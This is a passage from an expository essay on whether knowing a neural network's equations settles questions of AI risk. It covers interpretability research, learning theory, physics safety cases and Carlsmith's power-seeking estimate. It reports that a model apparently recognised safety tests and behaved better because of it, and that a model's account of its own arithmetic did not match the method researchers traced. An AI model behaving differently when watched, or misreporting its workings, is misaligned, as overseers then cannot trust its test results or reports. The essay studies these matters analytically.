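A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns, so 113 must divide k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and k is between 1 and 112, 113 must divide a + b − c, which happens only when c is the right answer.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network avoided this by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 gets 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4, because the waves all peak at 37 and mostly don't line up elsewhere.

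Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with a sum of five cosine waves, and the loss on unseen pairs went down. These tests make the explanation much more convincing than a plausible but untested story about the weights.

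They also found that the circular method had built up gradually inside the model while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The jump in accuracy came later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone watching only the test results would have had no warning. But the researchers designed their internal measures after they had worked out the finished method, so the example does not show that anyone could have predicted the jump.

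Networks can learn different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later experiments in which different training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways. So someone who knows the formula and the task still can't be sure which method a network uses.

Networks learned multiplication as successfully as addition, but researchers took longer to explain how. When they looked for waves with the tool that had worked for addition, they found a jumble of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to using the wrong tool. A version suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern, which showed that the network was converting multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, with 7 in place of 113, the successive powers of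 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 corresponds to the exponent 2, and 6 to the exponent 3. Adding the exponents gives 5, and the fifth number in the list is 5, which is the remainder of 2 × 6 = 12. Researchers could inspect the weights all along, but they needed the right idea to interpret them.

### Reading a large model

A commercial language model has far more weights, and nobody can say in one line what its task is. Its individual neurons are also hard to label, because each usually plays a part in several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got round this by building a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. The substitute replaced the neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which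 features contributed to a particular answer, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

Researchers gave a language model the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they traced the model's computation, "Dallas" appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

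To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92, and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach but not the one the researchers had traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. So asking a model how it works is not a reliable way to find out.

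Another experiment provides a counterexample to the claim that a next-word predictor cannot plan at all, although planning a line of verse is much less demanding than planning a takeover. The researchers had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". For 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed it.

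The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It also left out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. They warn against treating a clean result, one that finds nothing dangerous, as proof of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would miss such a mechanism 80 percent of the time. Even if the method never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower the inspector's estimate only to about 8 percent.

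By July 2026, Anthropic's researchers had a tool that is easier to apply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes inside a model affect the words it is likely to produce, either immediately or later. Suppose raising one internal number by 0.01 raises the score of the word "done" by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The rates of change are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. The lens calculates such averages over a thousand texts, for every internal number in a layer and every word in the vocabulary. It can then turn the model's internal state at any moment into a ranked list of the words that state tends to lead to.

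When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens also picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In safety tests it sometimes picked up "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had registered that it was being tested. Removing these internal representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test.

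In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens finds to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. That comparison concerns what the representations do. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small example on an openly available model, points out that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

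### What theory can predict

Mathematics may still have much to offer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) starts its case for optimism from the fact that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Researchers know the training rule and can record every weight at every step. The process is still hard to understand because billions of weights affect one another and the training data has no simple description. The paper also calls present understanding primitive and says that theory plays little part in the day-to-day work of building models.

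Older theory gives firm guarantees for simple systems. Suppose training picks one model from N possible ones, using m randomly chosen examples. Then, with 95 percent confidence, its error rate on new examples of the same kind will differ from its error rate in training by at most

√((ln N + ln 40) / 2m)

With 1,000 possible models and 10,000 examples, this comes to 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee. But the network that learned to add had about 225,000 weights. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2^7,200,000 possible networks, and with 3,831 training pairs the formula gives about 25, or 2,500 percentage points. That guarantee is true but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The network got nearly every new pair right. Sharper guarantees exist, but Simon and colleagues confirm that neural networks generally do better than classical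 theory can guarantee or explain.

Newer theory often predicts how training will go. A simple model of the loss near the bottom of a valley is ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s, the sharpness, is how sharply the valley curves. A training step of size η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so training overshoots the bottom but gets closer to it each time. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so training overshoots by more each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, here 20. In experiments where each step uses the whole training set, the sharpness of real networks typically rises to about this boundary and stays there, and theorists can largely explain why it stops rising. This success concerns the stability of training, not what the trained model will do.

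Theorists also study idealised networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. The results depend on how the starting weights are scaled down for larger networks. Under one choice, the network's internal representations barely change during training, while under another they adapt to the data, as they do in practice. So even in this idealised case, a prediction requires details of the set-up as well as the training rule.

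The best-known predictions are scaling laws, in which a model's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. For example, if loss is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a hundred times multiplies it by 0.79. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

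Nanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models improved abruptly on many tests while their loss fell steadily. This can happen when a task requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-step task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. The loss is also an average over an enormous amount of text, so it would hardly change if a model behaved terribly in one conversation in a million. Scaling laws are therefore much better evidence that a larger model will predict text well than that it will be safe or dangerous.

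### Does anybody understand these models?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that June. Anthropic said, slightly more cautiously, that its developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. These statements are largely about a different kind of knowledge from Rush's claim that we already know exactly what is happening, so they conflict with it less than they seem to.

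The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these kinds in *Vision* (1982), where he argued that an information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents its inputs. The implementation level is the machinery that carries out the procedure. For the network that adds, the computational level is addition followed by taking the remainder after division by 113, the algorithmic level is the method of angles and waves, and the implementation level is 225,000 weights being multiplied on a chip.

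Rush's equation, with every weight filled in, would give complete or nearly complete knowledge at the implementation level. The basic equations without the weights give much less, since they fit every model of the same design. Interpretability research studies the algorithmic level, where Amodei was right that most of a large model's procedures remain unknown. At the computational level, "it predicts the next word" describes the task in basic training but not what a finished agent will do with a company's accounts. People who know nothing about the agent's algorithm can still learn a good deal about what it will do by testing it, but only for situations that resemble the tests.

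According to AMNH's transcript, Rush also concluded that "there is no mind there". She may be right, but the equation doesn't establish it. Soares treated the gaps in interpretability as a reason for alarm. He asked the audience to imagine nuclear power station engineers saying that one team was trying to find out what was going on inside the plant and another was measuring whether it was currently exploding. The joke works because people already know what a reactor can do when it fails. It shows that ignorance about something known to be dangerous would be alarming, but not that a language model is dangerous.

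Matt Welsh wrote in the January 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM that nobody actually understands how large AI models work. Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, replied on the publication's website, questioning what "understanding" would mean here. Her example is a network that recognises dogs. People expect part of it to stand for a wet nose or for fur, but there is no reason it should use the features that people would list, and people may not use those features themselves. She thinks we know exactly how deep learning works, and that it only looks mysterious because we can't force its results into familiar concepts.

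The research on arithmetic supports the first half of her argument. Few people would have guessed that a network adds by going round a circle, and researchers who looked for the same waves in multiplication saw a jumble. But the evidence is against her claim that the search for meaningful features is misguided. Once researchers had suitable concepts, they could predict what would happen when they removed a frequency or replaced Texas with California. Understanding in this sense requires an explanation that correctly predicts what a model will do under conditions nobody has tried yet, even if the model doesn't think like a person. Someone judging the model's safety would want the same kind of explanation.

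By that standard, "nobody understands these models" is too sweeping. Axios called it indisputable that the companies don't know exactly why or how their models work, but three months earlier Lindsey and colleagues had described in some detail how one model adds 36 and 59. Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is also doubtful, at least if it refers to theory. Simon and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before physicists had developed thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before there was a good theory of flight. According to Axios, the AI companies themselves argue that nobody needs to understand a technology fully in order to control or trust it. That is true of many technologies, but people then need some other reason to trust them, such as a long record of use in conditions similar to those they will face.

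## When has basic theory settled whether something was dangerous?

Physicists have sometimes used theory to rule out a frightening outcome, but they have also at times been badly wrong about what nuclear reactions could do. Comparing the successes with the failures suggests what a theory must provide before anyone can rely on it for safety.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the air. The heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fusion would heat the nitrogen around them, and the reaction would spread. Calculations convinced them that this would not happen, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the best-known version of the calculation in 1946, but it is not clear how closely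 it follows the wartime reasoning.

The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which fast electrons radiate it away. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so they calculated a "safety factor", the losses divided by the gains. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

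Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it. Physicists express the chance of a reaction as a target area, in units called barns. The three assumed 2 barns for nitrogen, although experiments that fired other particles at nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. Even with this overestimate, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

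At around 100 billion degrees the safety factor was small, with losses no more than about 2.5 times the gains, and the physicists wanted better measurements. The wide margin was in the energy needed to reach such a temperature. The hot region would have to be at least 57 metres in radius, or the particles produced by fusion would escape before heating it. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if no energy were wasted. Fissioning a kilogram releases as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the total is about 25,000 megatons (millions of tons), or 1,700 times the yield of the largest bomb the United States has ever tested.

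Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, confirmed that the nitrogen reaction could not spread. They also calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

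These calculations answered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they could not be used to work out the chance of a nuclear war. Teller told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. Physicists could not fully answer these fears with theory alone, because they had built the collider to find out where their theories fail.

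They therefore added evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth and the Sun for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives the following estimates.

| | Collisions | Compared with the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| LHC, 10 years | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Earth, 4 billion years | 6.0 × 10^22 | 600,000 |
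| Sun, 4 billion years | 7.1 × 10^26 | 7.1 billion |

In effect, the LHC's ten-year programme has already happened naturally 600,000 times on the Earth and 7.1 billion times on the Sun. This limits the chance of disaster per collision. The Earth's record limits the risk of the whole programme to about 3 in 600,000, or 5 in a million, by the same calculation as for a language model whose test runs produce no harmful output. That limit is not very comforting when everyone's life is at stake, but the Sun's record lowers it to about 4 in 10 billion.

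These limits depend on cosmic-ray collisions being comparable to the collider's. The official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), assumes that special relativity applies to cosmic rays, which few physicists would dispute. According to the report, its estimate of the number of collisions would be lower if the rays were heavy nuclei instead of single protons. For iron, the estimate would fall by a factor of about 56, which is well within the Sun's margin.

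A bigger difficulty is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. If the LHC could make black holes that would consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago.

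Giddings and Mangano also argued that several physical theories imply tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. Even if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praise this structure because each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, objects that a CERN committee described the official report as "proof" of safety even though the argument from stars depended on eight particular white dwarfs.

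The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had overlooked this. By then the collider had been running for five years, and experts had relied on the argument without realising it was flawed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider had not been dangerous.

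### Moonshine

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people hoping to get power from the transmutation of atoms were deluding themselves. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in Nature, reports that he called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he reasoned that accelerating the protons would take more energy than the atoms would release when they broke apart. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that could give a proton an energy of 0.7 million electronvolts. Splitting a lithium nucleus with a proton releases about 17 million electronvolts, so the process would break even if one proton in 24 hit its target, but in practice almost all of them miss.

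Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was thinking about Rutherford's remark while walking through London that autumn when it occurred to him that neutrons might sustain a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being repelled. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those could split two more nuclei, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reactions started by a single neutron would have split most of the atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

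Rutherford's reasoning about protons was sound, but he was wrong to conclude that no method would work because this one used more energy than it produced. Some newspapers quoted a more careful version of his claim, limited to "the means at present at our disposal". Physicists had already discovered the neutron the year before, and the report in Nature predicted that it would be a very powerful tool for research.

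Szilard's idea did not settle the matter either. Suppose each reaction leads, on average, to k others. If k is 0.9, 1,000 reactions dwindle to about 0.2 after 80 rounds. If k is 1.1, they grow to about two million. The rule is the same in both cases, and Szilard did not yet know of a material for which k could be more than 1. Physicists discovered fission in uranium at the end of 1938. They knew from theory that they needed to find out how many neutrons it released, but they had to measure that number by experiment.

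### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. An official history, *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

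The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel. They supposedly treated it as almost inert, but fast neutrons can break it up and release tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of scientists who understood the basic theory but applied it in too narrow a model.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, reject this explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agree that lithium-7 was poorly understood in 1954, when the estimated chance of its producing tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 did not contribute very much to the yield. The Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own software.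 Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but few records survive and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. If they are right, experts repeated a wrong explanation for decades.

The planners also expected debris to stay in the upper atmosphere longer than it did, which the official history calls the key to the contamination. A large test in 1952, code-named Mike, had falsely reassured them, and they decided that they did not need to evacuate the nearby atolls beforehand. A twofold error in the yield would not have affected the argument about igniting the atmosphere, because bombs fell short of the necessary energy by a factor of more than a thousand, but the people living near Bikini had no such margin.

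### The chance that the argument is wrong

A scientist who calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion has really calculated what the chance is if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that it might not be. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

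P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

This is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated figure. The possible flaw accounts for 99.9 percent of the total. The next table uses the same assumptions about flaws and changes only the calculated risk.

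| Calculated risk | Part from a sound argument | Part from a possible flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0999 | 0.000001 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | practically 0 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |

The last row is realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. When the calculated probability is already that small, improving the calculation helps only if it also makes a flaw less likely.

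Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss an argument that put the risk from strangelets at the Brookhaven collider below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

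A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Three independent arguments that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed will all be flawed only one time in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, they will fail together about one time in a thousand, and adding more arguments that share the assumption won't change that.

The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. That chance is roughly the risk a sensible person would have assumed without hearing the argument. If a proof that dropping a pencil is safe contains a mistake, dropping the pencil is still safe. Ord and colleagues discuss this example because critics worried that their method would forbid everything. They reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems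 just as likely to do so.

The formula also applies to the claim that AI is harmless because it is just mathematics. If that argument is sound, the risk of catastrophe is zero. Someone who is 90 percent confident in it, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, should put it at 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 percent. For alarming arguments, the formula lowers the estimate. If an argument would make catastrophe 99 percent likely if sound, but has a 40 percent chance of being flawed, the same person should put the risk at 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 5, or about 61 percent. These inputs are invented, and the 5 percent has to come from somewhere other than the argument in question.

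### Do AI systems meet the same conditions?

The successful physics arguments had several advantages. They concerned a closed physical process, whose outcome did not depend on anyone's decisions. The physicists could show that even the worst case fell well short of disaster. They also had independent evidence, such as the survival of stars, or obtained it later by repeating the calculation. Bravo was a closed process too, but its planners lacked a wide margin, and Rutherford considered only one way of releasing the energy, which was not the most favourable.

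A language model on its own is a closed process, and in one respect it is better understood than a bomb, because engineers can read every number in it. But the harm occurs outside the model. When an agent sends an email or runs a program, the effects depend on who reads the email or which computers the program reaches.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made up for what they did not know about nitrogen by assuming the worst. The same approach offers no reassurance about an AI agent with internet access. The worst case is that the agent sends the most harmful sequence of commands possible, and nobody can show that this would be tolerable. To say that it will not send that sequence, or cannot find it, someone needs knowledge of the trained model that its basic equations do not provide.

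The margin of safety is also hard to estimate for AI. The physicists could compare the energy of a bomb with the energy needed to heat a ball of air. Researchers can measure how well a model writes software, but nobody knows what score would mean a takeover was possible, or whether a single score could show that. Present systems may well fall far short of that ability, but this conclusion would come from testing them and would need revising for each new model.

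There is also no equivalent of cosmic rays for AI, because nature has no long record of superintelligent machines. The closest natural comparison is human intelligence, which has been bad for many other species, but people differ from AI systems in so many ways that this is weak evidence of what the machines would do. Years of using AI without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety if the next system and its uses resemble the earlier ones, though the planners of Bravo also had a previous test to go on and still underestimated the yield.

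Some narrow AI systems do meet the conditions. Suppose a neural network controls a 2,000-watt heater in a greenhouse that loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Even if the network never turns the heater off, the greenhouse will get at most 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 degrees warmer than the outside air, ignoring sunshine. Someone who has never seen the network can work this out, because the limit comes from the heater. Similarly, if a spam filter can only move messages between two folders, the worst it can do is put every message in the wrong one. That could make somebody miss a job offer, but it could not start a pandemic.

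The networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions are a harder case, because bad advice could kill people. The researchers who verified some of their properties had to examine the networks themselves, and their proofs do not cover a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice. A system with a narrow subject can also have broad effects. A model that only designs proteins may never send an email or run a program, but those limits would not contain the harm if somebody made a toxin it had designed.

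## Which kinds of knowledge does a judgment of AI risk need?

An AI system usually does serious harm only after several things have gone wrong. The system has to be capable of the harm, and either training leaves it with a dangerous fault or somebody decides to misuse it. The developer then misses the problem or releases the system anyway, and the people and institutions around it fail to contain the damage. People who train models know a lot about their abilities and faults. But judging the risk also takes knowledge of business and politics, to predict what a company will release when a competitor is ahead and how a government will react to a first accident.

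### Six premises and their probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each step in one such sequence. At the time, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He asked how likely it was that humanity would permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best people at something important, such as science, hacking or military strategy. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

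| Premise | Probability | Knowledge it mostly needs | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | Machine learning, computing costs | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Economics, military affairs | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Machine learning, how companies decide | 12.8% |
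| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Regulation, computer security | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | History, politics, defence | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Ethics | 5.4% |

The premises and probabilities are Carlsmith's. The third column is only a rough guide. The last column gives the total with that row's premise set to 100 percent and the other five unchanged.

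With his own numbers, the total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising both of the 40 percent figures to 57 percent would have been enough to bring the total above 10 percent. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

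The multiplication is easy to get wrong. Suppose major damage has a 65 percent chance if safe systems are much harder to build, and a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) if they are not. Someone who overlooked the condition would average the two cases, using the 40 percent chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and get 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 5 = 29 percent. Multiplying by 29 percent instead of 65 would lower the total to 2.3 percent, less than half the correct figure.

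Carlsmith also points out that AI systems could take power without all six premises being true, so his total is a lower bound on that risk. Soares thinks it may be more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternatives, any one of which would be enough. For example, if five things must all go right, and each independently has a 90 percent chance, there is a 41 percent chance that something will go wrong. Which approach is better depends on whether one success can make up for several failures, as a successful ban would make up for a lack of progress in safety research.

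### What machine learning could settle

If a researcher knew for certain that the systems Carlsmith describes can be built and that safe ones will be much harder to build, her estimate of the risk, using his other four figures, would be 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 20 percent. She would have good reason to worry, but the outcome would still depend on what people did.

If she knew instead that such systems were impossible, she could rule out this particular route to catastrophe without any historical knowledge. So technical knowledge could in principle be enough to reassure her here, but not enough to show that catastrophe was likely. This partly supports Rush's way of arguing at the Asimov debate, although her equation does not show that such systems are impossible.

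Even the premise about how hard it is to build safe systems is partly about people, because it concerns flawed systems that somebody would want to deploy. Carlsmith expects testing to reveal many faults, and expects regulation, lawsuits and public anger to make risky systems less attractive. But he also expects some developers to deploy them anyway, because they are profitable or a rival might deploy first. An engineer may be able to measure how often a model cheats without knowing how much cheating a chief executive will accept.

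The later premises depend even more on institutions. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Societies can suffer losses on that scale and stay in control. He also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. A frightening failure might therefore bring a strong response. But climate change makes him pessimistic about international cooperation.

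*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their overall estimate was 1 percent. They put major damage at 25 percent, compared with his 65, and the permanent loss of human power at 5 percent, compared with his 40. Changing only that last figure would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. He did not move far towards their view. A better grasp of the training rule would not resolve this eightfold disagreement about whether people could regain control.

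His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers the deliberate design of a malevolent AI the strongest argument against sceptics, because nothing seems able to stop someone from attempting it. But the size of that risk depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe, what else they would need, and how often the police catch them first. For an engineered virus, a virologist would know which laboratory steps are difficult, and a machine-learning researcher could test whether a model helps with them.

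### A hiring system

Present harms require a different mix of knowledge. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company. The company interviews the 330 applicants its AI system ranks highest, of whom 200 are men and 130 are women. The women's selection rate is 65 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a figure below 80 percent counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. A statistician such as Rush would be well qualified to measure this gap and to say whether chance could explain it.

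An engineer might then discover that the system marks down applicants who have spent time out of work. She would know that deleting sex from the data may not help, because a career break can be a proxy for it. But somebody has to know whether a career break matters for the job. It might matter for a pilot who has not flown for three years but probably doesn't for someone who stacks shelves. A lawyer would need to know this too, because an employer can defend a method that disadvantages one group by showing that it selects for something the job requires.

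The size of the harm also depends on the recruiters. At the men's rate, 70 more women would have had interviews, and if one interview in five leads to a job, women lost about 14 jobs. If the recruiters had ignored the ranking for half of the interviews and treated men and women alike in those, the loss would have been about 7. Someone who works in the office may know how often the recruiters ignore the ranking, but nobody can learn that from the model's weights.

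### Doing the work and understanding it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) use their own work to distinguish two kinds of expertise. A sociologist who starts studying physicists has no expertise in physics. With effort she may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough to have interesting conversations with physicists and analyse what they do. She will rarely acquire contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to physics.

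Collins and Evans take their main example from Cumbria in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive material from the 1986 Chernobyl accident on sheep pastures. The local farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep behaved on the hills and where the rainwater went. They also had long experience of farming near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. In some respects, they knew more about the problem than the government's scientists did, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise and that the scientists lacked, or did not use, the interactional expertise needed to learn from them.

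Only one side needed to understand the other, so the farmers did not have to learn radiation physics if the scientists were willing to learn about sheep. But only people who understand both kinds of knowledge can take responsibility for combining them. By this standard, someone who wants to estimate the overall risk from AI needs to be able to follow and question several kinds of specialist, and to recognise when one of them has moved on to another's subject, but she does not need to be able to train a model. Learning to do this takes much longer than a brief study of the mathematics. Collins and Evans report that some sociologists, after years of practice at it, failed to learn enough about certain sciences to analyse them properly.

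They think scientists speaking outside their own specialism should have no more authority than other citizens in a public decision about a technical matter. A Nobel Prize winner in chemistry would therefore have no special authority on sheep. This may go slightly too far, since a chemist can probably read a graph of contamination better than most people, though being able to read the graph doesn't mean the chemist knows what happens on the hills.

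### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) examines what goes wrong when experts judge matters outside their field. He describes an expert as someone who has enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser has this competence in one field but passes judgment in another where they lack it. Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Another is the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who called philosophy useless.

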